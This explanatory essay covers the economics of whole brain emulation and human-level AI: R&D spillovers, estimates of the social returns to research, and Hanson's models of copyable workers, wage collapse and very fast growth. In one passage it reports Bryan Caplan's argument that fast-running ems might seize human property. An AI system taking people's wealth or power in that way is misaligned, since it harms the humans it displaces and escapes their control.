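# Economic Spillovers from Whole Brain Emulation and Human-Level AI

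## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in detail and build a computer model that behaves as the original did. Human-level AI would be software that does people's mental work without copying anyone's brain. Neither exists yet. Several economists and futurists expect both to affect the economy in much the same way, because a machine that can do human mental work can also do research, and more research should speed up innovation across science and engineering. The gains would reach people who never owned or hired such a machine.

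The argument has four steps. First, mental work becomes cheap to copy, because once one machine can do a chemist's thinking, a second needs only more hardware and electricity. Second, much of the new labour goes into research. Third, the research produces ideas that anyone can use. Fourth, those ideas make the whole economy richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) imagines billions of virtual research assistants that run a hundred times faster than people and invent better chips, robots and medical technologies. Some of these inventions feed back into the first step, since better chips can run more assistants.

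Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. Jones also describes a less dramatic scenario, in which AI may simply be the latest invention that keeps growth from slowing. Automation has gone on for 150 years, through engines, electricity and semiconductors, while American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, raises a related difficulty: growth models link more researchers to more growth, but the economy has already added a great many researchers.

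The gain from faster research is also separate from the gain from having more workers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model both in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. But faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, because physical tasks still slow research in the model and new ideas take years to accumulate. The economists think the productivity figure is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation.

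### Spillovers and non-rival ideas

Until recently, millions of children in developing countries died of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids from sick children. The remedy, oral rehydration therapy, is a recipe for dissolving a little sugar, some salts and a few cheap minerals in water in the right proportions. It is a favourite example of Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how ideas drive growth. Jones (2019) retells it in *Paul Romer*.

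The recipe illustrates two terms. A *spillover* is a benefit of research or technology that goes to people who didn't pay for it, in this case families who never funded a laboratory. Something is *non-rival* if any number of people can use it at once without using it up; Jones prefers the plainer phrase "infinitely usable". The recipe is non-rival, while the sugar in the glass is rival because only one child can drink it.

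Non-rivalry and spillovers are different, though people often confuse them. Non-rivalry is a property of the idea itself, while a spillover depends on who is able and allowed to use the idea. A patent can stop others from using a non-rival idea for years, and a society can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. Still, ideas usually spread beyond the people who developed them. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, describe how firms copy or learn from each other's research without paying its full cost, and they note that inventors struggle to collect the whole benefit even under a well-designed patent system.

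Non-rivalry matters for growth because of a simple piece of reasoning about factories. Let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for everything rival that goes into production (workers, buildings, materials), and F(A, X) for output. Build a second factory identical to the first, and output doubles:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Nobody has to invent the product again for the second factory. So if the stock of ideas doubles as well, and more knowledge is useful at all, output more than doubles:

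F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which people do not have to divide among themselves. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive. So in Romer's theory, adding researchers can eventually make everyone better off, while adding car workers mostly increases the number of cars produced.

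The file that describes a trained or scanned mind is non-rival, like any software, but a running copy is rival because it uses processors, memory and power that nothing else can use at the same time. Running more copies therefore adds to X, while only what the copies discover adds to A. The spillover argument depends on these additions to A.

### Emulation, simulation and human-level AI

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator for an old computer runs the old programs by reproducing, step by step, what the computer's processor and memory did. It does not model the voltages in the circuits. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University, applied the idea to brains. A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of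 detail. A *brain simulation* matches some of a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the workings that cause them.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. In it, a brain's state changes from moment to moment by a rule f, which depends on the current state and sensory input, and a model's state changes by a rule g. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, g is the same rule as f apart from a relabelling of the states. Matching the outputs is difficult because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two runs have nothing in common. Even a perfect copy of a real brain would probably not match the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard,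 which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own background noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), uses a diary to illustrate the difference between a language model and an emulation. A language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on everything a person wrote in a diary will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory, or report that there was none. The model can't do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

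The diary model does not recreate the diary's author, but it might still be very good at chemistry. *Human-level AI* therefore needs a separate definition. It means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, at a comparable or lower cost. It need not resemble a brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles. Cost matters as much as ability in this definition, because a machine that did a chemist's thinking for a thousand times a chemist's salary would change very little.

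### What the two routes share and where they differ

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts emulation as one kind of AI. This is reasonable for the growth argument because both technologies lead to software workers, which their owners can copy, back up and, with fast enough hardware, run faster than a human brain. A human chemist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. By contrast, Hanson (1994) observed in *If Uploads Come First* that a copy of an emulated worker is ready to work at once, and that the number of copies can grow as fast as factories make the hardware and somebody pays for it. Both points also apply to copies of an AI system.

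Hanson likens emulation to "porting" software, or moving an existing program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Emulation would likewise need a good model of small brain parts, such as cells and synapses, but little understanding of how they combine to produce intelligence. The AI route is more like writing a new program, although today's engineers train their systems on data rather than writing the intelligence line by line. An emulation would have a particular person's skills and memories, and probably their motives, though 80,000 Hours doubts whether the motives would survive in so alien an environment.

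Costs differ for a related reason. An emulation has to run whatever biological detail turns out to matter, while a designed system does not. Schons describes a 2024 effort at Fudan University in China to simulate all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model still ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It had far fewer connections per neuron than a real brain, and the researchers had largely guessed its wiring from a coarse scan.

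The two routes differ most in how far each has come. Emulation research has reached insects. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The model's wiring came from a real fly, but whether it counts as an emulation depends on how much else a faithful copy needs. Schons's list of requirements includes hormones, some cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring by which a brain learns. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

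In December 2026, by contrast, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No system yet does essentially all human mental work, but AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI laboratories, so human-level AI is not far off.

### Two kinds of spillover

Discussions of emulation in particular tend to mix up the benefits of using finished minds with the benefits of the research programme that builds them. If a million emulated chemists found a better battery, everyone who owns a phone would gain from the chemists' work. If microscopists trying to map a brain found a cheaper way to image tissue, hospitals would gain from the research even if no one ever emulated a brain.

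Sandberg and Bostrom give several examples of benefits from the programme. Biologists could test hypotheses faster and more cheaply on sufficiently realistic virtual animals than on live ones. Virtual bodies could help surgeons practise and doctors try out treatments. AI research might also benefit, if researchers learned to simulate the brain's small circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system.

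Benefits of this sort arrive early and in pieces, even if the whole project never succeeds. Benefits from finished minds require a working machine at an affordable price, and then they could grow with the number of copies. We can therefore learn little about either source from evidence about the other. A better microscope, for example, is not evidence that copied researchers would speed up growth.

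The line is less clear for designed AI, because companies can sell each unfinished version. People already use partly capable AI systems for research and other work, whereas an emulation of a fly's brain cannot do a job such as accounting.

### Where the argument came from

The economic case for emulation goes back to Robin Hanson's 1994 essay in *Extropy* magazine. After nine years in AI research, Hanson thought that designing intelligence might be among the hardest tasks people ever face. If so, computers could become powerful enough to run a copied brain before anyone knew how to write an artificial one. Hanson called the copies "uploads", later "ems", and argued that they would multiply, push wages down and raise total wealth. He barely discussed research, remarking only, with a reference to the economist Julian Simon, that knowledge seems to grow faster when the population is larger.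 The claim that the copies' discoveries would benefit the whole economy also depends on the economics of ideas that Romer published in 1990.

By 2008 the economic motive was one of several. Sandberg and Bostrom list reasons of four sorts for taking emulation seriously:

- **Research.** Emulation is where the modelling of neurons and brain systems leads in the end, and could serve neuroscience as a long-term goal. It would help scientists to understand the brain and give them a test bed for experiments. Partial results could also feed into brain-inspired computing, with uses in pattern recognition, AI and links between brains and computers.
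- **Economics.** Copyable brains could have an immense impact, for which they cite Hanson, and even a small chance of something so large deserves study.
- **Individual benefit.** People could keep back-up copies of themselves, if emulation were affordable and they could accept a copy as the same person.
- **Philosophy.** A working emulation would test theories about the mind and personal identity, and might amount to a radical new form of human enhancement.

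They also saw that if human-level AI came first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear, although powerful AI might also speed up neuroscience and so help build emulations for other purposes.

More recent arguments for pursuing emulation emphasize science and medicine. Zanichelli and colleagues mention basic insight into the brain, a quick way to test psychiatric and neurological treatments, and perhaps AI that is easier to align with human values because its architecture resembles ours. They do not mention copyable workers. Schons became interested in emulation because it might help align AI with human values, but has grown less sure of this as AI has advanced rapidly. Schons now presents emulation chiefly as a tool for discovering how nature solves computational problems and for running some experiments on a computer before trying them in living brains.

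## How spillovers from research are measured

A firm that develops a better battery earns a profit from it, which economists call the *private return* to its research. The *social return* is the combined gain to everyone, including the firm, the customers who would have paid more than the price, the competitors who copy the design and the inventors who later build on it. The social return is usually larger than the private return, but it can be smaller when the firm earns its profit mainly by taking sales from a competitor, which leaves the economy little better off. The claim that AI or emulated researchers would enrich everyone depends on how large the social return is, and nearly all the evidence on its size comes from research by people.

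Economists began with single inventions. In 1958 Zvi Griliches added up several decades of American spending on hybrid corn research, compared it with the value of the extra harvests, and found about $7 of benefit for every $1 spent. Later studies of 37 industrial innovations put the median social return at 71 percent a year. But economists rarely write case studies of failures, and most research projects that fail cost money too. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, get round this by treating the whole economy as one case study. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Stanford economist who imagined billions of virtual research assistants.)

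### Counting the whole economy's research

If the United States stopped all research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumed the same projects, it would save a year's R&D spending, about 2.7 percent of output. But every later invention would arrive a year late, so in each future year people would be poorer by one year's growth, or about 1.8 percent.

To compare a single saving with a permanent loss, economists use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that people must wait for it. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's output, today. Let g be the growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate and x/y the share of output spent on R&D. Then:

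benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y) = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

A dollar of R&D yields about $13 of benefits on average. The spending includes failed projects and duplicated work. Sales that one firm took from another cancel out, because only total output counts. The estimate rises to $19 at the British government's discount rate of 3.5 percent and falls to $9.50 at the American government's 7 percent.

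The calculation's weak point is its assumption that income per person would stop growing without R&D. It attributes all of that growth to measured research, and Jones and Summers discuss several reasons why this might overstate research's contribution.

Research takes time to produce economic returns. One estimate uses a delay of three years for product development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research, for an average of 6.5 years when weighted by US spending on each.

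New ideas may also need new equipment. A better microprocessor design is worth nothing until someone builds the machinery to make it, so perhaps the cost of that machinery belongs in the calculation. Net investment by American businesses averages 4.0 percent of output, so including it raises the total cost from 2.7 to 6.7 percent of output. A broader estimate, covering all the capital needed to keep up with growth, raises it to 9.0 percent. A milder correction assumes that ideas are useful without new equipment but attributes a third of growth to the capital people add as they get richer.

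| Assumption, each applied separately | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| A third of growth credited to capital | $8.9 |
| Net business investment added to costs | $5.3 |
| All growth-related capital added to costs | $4.0 |

Some growth comes from neither R&D nor equipment. Adding venture capital, as a stand-in for the inventive work of start-ups, makes little difference because it averages under 0.3 percent of output. Learning on the job could matter more. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, for example, productivity rose without any formal investment. If half of all growth came without formal investment, every figure in the table would halve. Even the lowest figure would fall to $1 only if three-quarters of growth did.

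Other corrections raise the return. Official statistics probably understate growth because they miss some improvements in products. Correcting for a bias of 1.1 percentage points a year, the central estimate of a 1996 commission, raises the baseline to $21.5. GDP also captures little of the value of longer lives, though about 30 percent of American R&D goes to health. Countries also benefit from each other's research, and treating the G7 as a single economy gives a baseline of $17.6. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate. The exact figure is uncertain, but it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which research returns less than it costs.

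### Separating shared knowledge from captured sales

This method assumes that research drives growth, so it cannot show whether that is true. Economists compare firms to find evidence of causation. Other firms learn from a firm's research but may also lose customers to that firm, and a simple comparison would not separate the two effects.

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology often sell to different customers. A firm's research should help firms that use similar technology in other markets, and harm firms that compete for the same customers with different technology.

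The economists measure how close two firms are in technology by comparing their patents. They calculate the share of each firm's patents in each of several hundred technology classes, then score how similar the two firms' shares are, from 0 (no class in common) to 1 (the same mix). A firm with half its patents in batteries and half in motors would score about 0.7 with a firm that patented only batteries. They measure closeness in markets the same way, using shares of sales by industry. For each firm, they then add up all other firms' accumulated research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in markets.

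A link between one firm's success and its neighbours' research could still be misleading. A surge in demand for phones, for example, might lead every firm with phone technology to do more research and also make them all look more productive, even if none learned from the others. So the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. A more generous credit in one state makes research cheaper for firms with laboratories there, for reasons that have little to do with how similar firms elsewhere are likely to do. If those other firms then do better, knowledge has probably spread.

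In the 2013 study, the private return was 21 percent a year and the social return 55 percent. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with data up to 2015 and almost three times as many firms. A firm sold about 2 percent more with the same workers and equipment when its technological neighbours had done 10 percent more research. When its market rivals had done 10 percent more, its productivity hardly changed but its stock-market value fell by nearly 1 percent. This is what one would expect if rivals' research takes away a firm's customers without making the firm less productive.

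The returns follow from a short calculation. In the typical firm, sales are 2.345 times accumulated research spending. A 1 percent increase in research raises the firm's own output by 0.015 percent and other firms' output by a total of 0.231 percent. The firm also gains the equivalent of 0.043 percent by taking business from rivals, if half of what the rivals lose is output and the rest is lower prices. Therefore:

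social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent a year

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent a year

By these figures, nearly three-quarters of what a firm earns from its research is business taken from rivals, while most of the benefit to society goes to other firms that learn from the research. Lucking and colleagues also loosely describe the result as $4 of social benefit for every $1 of research. The four-to-one figure is the ratio of the annual social return to the annual private return, so it isn't comparable with the dollar figures in the table.

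The calculation treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, but Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches. In the update, the apparent effect of neighbours' research on a firm's market value fell by two-thirds under the tax-credit test, so part of it was probably due to a boom the firms shared. The social return depends on the effect on productivity, which held up.

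Comparisons between firms also leave out universities and government laboratories. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified the major postwar changes in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. Extra civilian research raised business productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 140 to 210 percent. That is much higher than the firm-level figure, though their later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), concludes that their estimates broadly agree with others for private or total R&D. In a study of the National Institutes of Health that Jones and Summers review, an extra $10 million of funding led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, half of them for diseases that the money had not targeted.

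### Which fields feed which

Returns to research differ greatly between fields, which an average does not show. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) traced where knowledge goes using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices. Because patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, they calculated what share of the citations from each of 131 fields went to each of the others.

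A few fields receive a large share of all citations but seldom cite lower-ranked fields. Medical science, computing, semiconductors and other basic electrical parts, and electronic communication rank highest, followed by measuring and testing. The order changes little from one decade to the next and is similar in most large economies.

Citations alone don't prove that one field influences another, since the two might boom together. But a shared boom would show up in both directions, while influence should follow the citations. If chemists cite work on measuring instruments and instrument makers ignore chemistry, a burst of new instruments should lead to more chemistry patents, but not the reverse. Liu and Ma found this one-way pattern across American industries. Earlier patents in the fields an industry cites predicted its later patents, but those in the fields that cite it did not. The result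 also held in a test based on research tax credits, similar to the one used for firms. Liu and Ma also checked whether the citations merely reflected which industries buy from each other, and found only a weak overlap.

A patent's influence falls by half in about four years, and spillovers between countries are weaker than those within the United States. Liu and Ma acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure. Citations also don't capture what researchers learn from each other without patenting it.

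A thousand machine researchers would benefit the economy more in some fields than in others. Computing is perhaps the easiest field to put them in, since many of its experiments run on computers, and many other fields build on it. Medicine is just as central, but clinical trials with patients are slower than experiments in software.

### Do the returns carry over to machine researchers?

All these estimates describe human research at roughly its historical scale. The social return that Lucking and colleagues calculate was about as high in 2015 as in 1985, even though the number of American researchers grew substantially. But the economy grew too, and R&D stayed a roughly constant share of output, so this stability does not show that returns would hold up if millions of machine researchers arrived within a few years.

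The marginal return to research is the gain from doing a little more of it than people do now. Jones and Summers estimate it with a growth model in which extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. They vary the amount of duplication, each time adjusting how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones so that the model still matches American growth. With mild duplication, an extra dollar spent on research returns $9.0. With severe duplication, where doubling research effort yields only 17 percent more new ideas, it still returns $3.7.

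Both figures apply to small increases in research effort, and the gap between them widens quickly for larger ones. If the same relationships held for a hundredfold increase, ideas would arrive about 63 times as fast with mild duplication but less than three times as fast with severe duplication. The high returns in past data are compatible with either, so we can't tell from them how much a very large increase in researchers would achieve.

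Cheaper research would offset some of the loss from duplicated work, because the return per dollar depends on what research costs, not on how many researchers do it. If machines made research ten times cheaper, today's budget would fund ten times as much of it. Even with severe duplication, new ideas would then arrive about 70 percent faster.

However, machines would make the thinking in research cheap without necessarily making laboratories and factories cheap. A thousand copies of a chemist would still have to share the existing reactors. In the lowest estimate in the table, R&D costs 2.7 percent of output and new capital costs 6.3 percent, so if research became free, the benefit per dollar would rise only from $4.0 to $5.7. Faster growth wouldn't raise that figure, because the capital needed would grow in proportion, though the total gain would be larger.

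There is also reason to expect machine researchers to do better than the human record suggests. People are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted how those start-ups later performed. Jones and Summers infer that the next project to be funded may be about as good as those already funded. If so, cheap machine researchers could try many ideas that nobody has had time for, at least those that can be tested by thinking or computing alone.

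Copies could also easily share what they learn. Human laboratories often repeat each other's failures because nobody published them. The owner of a thousand machine researchers could give them all the same notes, including those on failed experiments, or train one in a new technique and then copy it. The owner would also have a strong reason to divide up the work, whereas separate human teams often compete to reach the same result.

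Copying a researcher's mind passes on everything the researcher knows, but it doesn't combine what two copies learned separately. Copies are also likely to share the same hunches, so a thousand of them may explore less than a thousand different people would. Competing owners would still race each other and keep their notes secret, which would limit spillovers because knowledge has to leave the company to count as one.

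Companies would also choose their machines' research projects by private return, much of which comes from taking rivals' customers. In the 2013 study, this rivalry was strongest among drug companies, probably because many of them develop "me-too" drugs, which are close variants of existing medicines. Cheap machine researchers could produce many more me-too drugs.

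## What happens to an economy when minds can be copied

Besides doing research, copied minds would keep accounts, draft contracts and run factories. Most of Robin Hanson's work on emulation is about this ordinary labour. Hanson, who became an economist at George Mason University after his 1994 essay, has since written a formal model, a magazine article and a book on the subject. In them he develops his early claim that copying would lower wages but raise total wealth, and predicts that growth would speed up enormously.

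### Machines that help workers and then replace them

So far, computers seem to have raised wages more than they have lowered them. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first drafted in 1998, Hanson explains how they could later do the opposite. He ranks all jobs from those best suited to computers to those where people have the greatest advantage. Different jobs complement each other, so a computer that does one job well makes people in other jobs more valuable. Within a single job, however, computers and people are substitutes, and the employer picks the cheaper one.

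As computer prices fall, computers take over one job after another. Nobody invents machine intelligence on a particular date in this model. There is only a border between computer jobs and human jobs, and it keeps moving. Human wages follow a simple rule:

wage = constant × output per person × share of jobs that people still do

While computers do few jobs, the share of jobs left to people hardly changes, and wages rise with output. Later, that share can shrink faster than output grows, and wages fall. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person would more than double,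 but people would have only a third as many kinds of work, so their wages would fall by about a quarter.

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Ems would be about as good as people at most tasks, so the jobs they threaten form a wide, flat plateau. Once ems became slightly cheaper than people, the sea would cover nearly all of it at once. Designed AI need not have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so it could take over some kinds of work years before others, which would spread the change out.

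### Tenfold growth without faster invention

Hanson's simplest version of the model shows most clearly where the extra growth comes from. Output depends on general technology (A), labour (L), ordinary computers (M) and all other capital (K), which includes buildings and education:

output = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. One percent more labour, for example, raises output by 0.25 percent. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. This assumption is more pessimistic than Romer's reasoning about the second factory, and Hanson chose it to avoid runaway growth.

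Labour includes both people and machine workers. At first a machine worker costs more than it earns, so nobody builds one. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers for as long as they pay. Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. His growth formula then gives:

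growth before = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent a year

growth after = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent a year

The top of each fraction adds up technical progress, population growth and falling computer prices, weighted by how much each matters. The bottom reflects reinvestment, because part of any extra output is invested in capital that produces more output. When machines can do people's work, labour's weight of 0.25 shifts from the human population, which grows slowly, to computers, which get cheaper quickly. This makes the top five times larger. Labour also becomes something factories can make, which halves the bottom.

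| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | doubles every 16 years | doubles every 18 months |
| Wages | rise 2.8 percent a year | halve every two years |
| Number of workers | grows 1.5 percent a year | doubles about every 10 months |

The tenfold rise in growth doesn't depend on faster research. General technology improves by 1 percent a year both before and after the change, and computer prices fall no faster than they did. If machine researchers did speed up general technology, growth would rise further. Copying minds would also roughly double the effect of technical progress on growth. By the same formula, an extra percentage point of progress adds 2.1 points to growth in the old economy and 4.3 points in the new one, where more of the extra output can go into building workers.

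The jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling as soon as machine workers became affordable, the formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3 percent a year, which is no faster than before. Making computers cheaper takes a great deal of research. The model leaves out this important part of innovation by assuming that the research keeps succeeding, so it does not show that innovation is unnecessary.

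In the model, new machines are also ready as soon as someone pays for them, and nothing wears out. Both assumptions make growth faster than it would really be. If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that people kept a fifth of labour's former weight, output would double every 27 months rather than every 18. Wages in those jobs would rise with the economy. Raising all three exponents by a fifth would instead cut the doubling time to less than six months.

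Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves as companies gain production experience. In that version, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4 percent of labour's weight. At 4 percent, growth can no longer stay steady and keeps accelerating. He set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative. Models in which machines also do the research have a similar feedback loop.

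Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that ems that think faster than people would not add much to growth, because the cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed. One em running at a thousand times human speed would cost about as much as a thousand ems at ordinary speed.

### Why wages would fall towards the cost of running an em

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to find its life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than this minimum, another copy is worth making, and each new copy pushes the wage down a little. Just a few lawyers willing to be copied can bring down the wage of all contract lawyers, and a large fraction of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

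A small example shows how wages can fall while wealth rises. In an economy of 100 people, each earns $50,000 a year in wages, and an em costs $5,000 a year to run, including whatever it needs to be willing to work. Labour's exponent is 0.25, as in Hanson's model, and everything else stays fixed. Investors add ems until one more worker would produce only $5,000 of extra output a year, which happens at about 2,150 workers.

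| | Before ems | With ems |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 2,150 |
| Wage | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total output | $20 million | $43 million |
| Total wages | $5 million | $11 million |
| Income of owners | $15 million | $32 million |

The wage falls by 90 percent, but output more than doubles because there are over twenty times as many workers. Even after the ems cover their running costs, the 100 people together receive almost $33 million a year, up from $20 million. The income of a person who owns an equal share of the capital rises from $200,000 a year to nearly $330,000, while that of someone who owns no capital falls from $50,000 to $5,000.

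Hanson therefore advised people to own a variety of assets before ems arrive, and perhaps to sell shares in their future wages. If governments felt they had to act, he preferred a tax on ems to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without ems. Such compensation works only if governments can identify the losers, and Hanson admitted that governments have often failed to make such deals.

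In *The Age of Em*, Hanson roughly estimates that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Wages could fall the same way with designed AI, but without a search for people willing to live on so little, because the owner would rent out copies at whatever price covered their costs.

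In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan doubts that people would keep their wealth for long. Thousands of years could pass for fast ems during one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that people would live like retirees, and that he could say little about what would follow the first year or two.

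Caplan also expects owners to copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. Their disagreement matters a great deal for the ems but less for growth, because an owner can take little from a worker that earns little more than its running costs.

### The pattern in past growth

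Hanson has another argument for very fast growth, which is based on history and doesn't involve ems at all. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He concluded that the economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for long periods, with sudden jumps between them. The IEEE Spectrum article gives these rounded figures:

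| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

According to the article, the economy will soon double every week to month if the next jump is as large as the last two. But dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 60 or 250 gives about three months or three weeks. The article's shorter times fit Hanson's earlier statistical work better. In his preferred version, the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and another jump of the usual size leads to a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

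The forecast rests on very little data. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, but they contain only two jumps between economic eras. Most of the early output figures come from population estimates, since historians have no direct record of output. For the foraging era before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million well over a million years later.

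Hanson checked the method against the 20th century. Using only data up to 1900, one version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version, which also produced the forecast of about two weeks, predicted only 22-fold growth. The method's dates for the next jump were no more reliable. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging, the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got a later date, 2072, by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains over half a billion years.

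Researchers disagree about whether economic growth has really come in jumps. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, points out that today's fast growth could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. David Roodman, who has built a model of continuous acceleration, finds sudden jumps plausible in his comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, partly because his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820. But he complains that Hanson and others seldom test systematically how well their curves fit, and that nobody has a simple theory that produces such jumps. He also notes that if the pattern continued, another jump could follow within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. Garfinkel suspects that growth before modern times was too irregular to fit any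 simple curve.

In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) offers an informal explanation for the jumps, arguing that each came from a better way to spread innovations. Natural selection spread them through reproduction, and human culture through imitation. He is less sure about the more recent cases, but suggests that farming probably connected distant groups through travel, trade and conquest, and that industry perhaps grew out of networks of scientists who shared techniques across Europe.

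This explanation weakens the historical case for ems. Hanson concedes that better spread of innovations was not his main reason for expecting fast growth in an em economy, which makes such an economy "a substantial deviation from prior trends". If past jumps did come from better ways to spread ideas, the next might come from something quite different from ems, such as the new kinds of language or better economic incentives that Hanson mentions.

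His reason for choosing machine labour doesn't depend on the historical pattern. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes to wages, while industries such as farming, energy and transport are each a small part of the economy. Even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to total growth, whereas cheap labour would affect almost everything. This is a good reason to expect large effects from ems or human-level AI, but it isn't enough to predict how fast the economy would grow.

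### Could an economy double every month?

*The Age of Em* assumes the economy doubles every month, about eighteen times as fast as in the formal model. The figure comes partly from the historical pattern and partly from estimates of how quickly factories could copy themselves. Engineers had built a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. With ems, factories could also produce the workers to run each new machine.

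Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". He says a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any essential job that ems do badly and people must still do at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He also thinks almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false, and that a printer and a rough historical pattern are too little evidence to believe this one.

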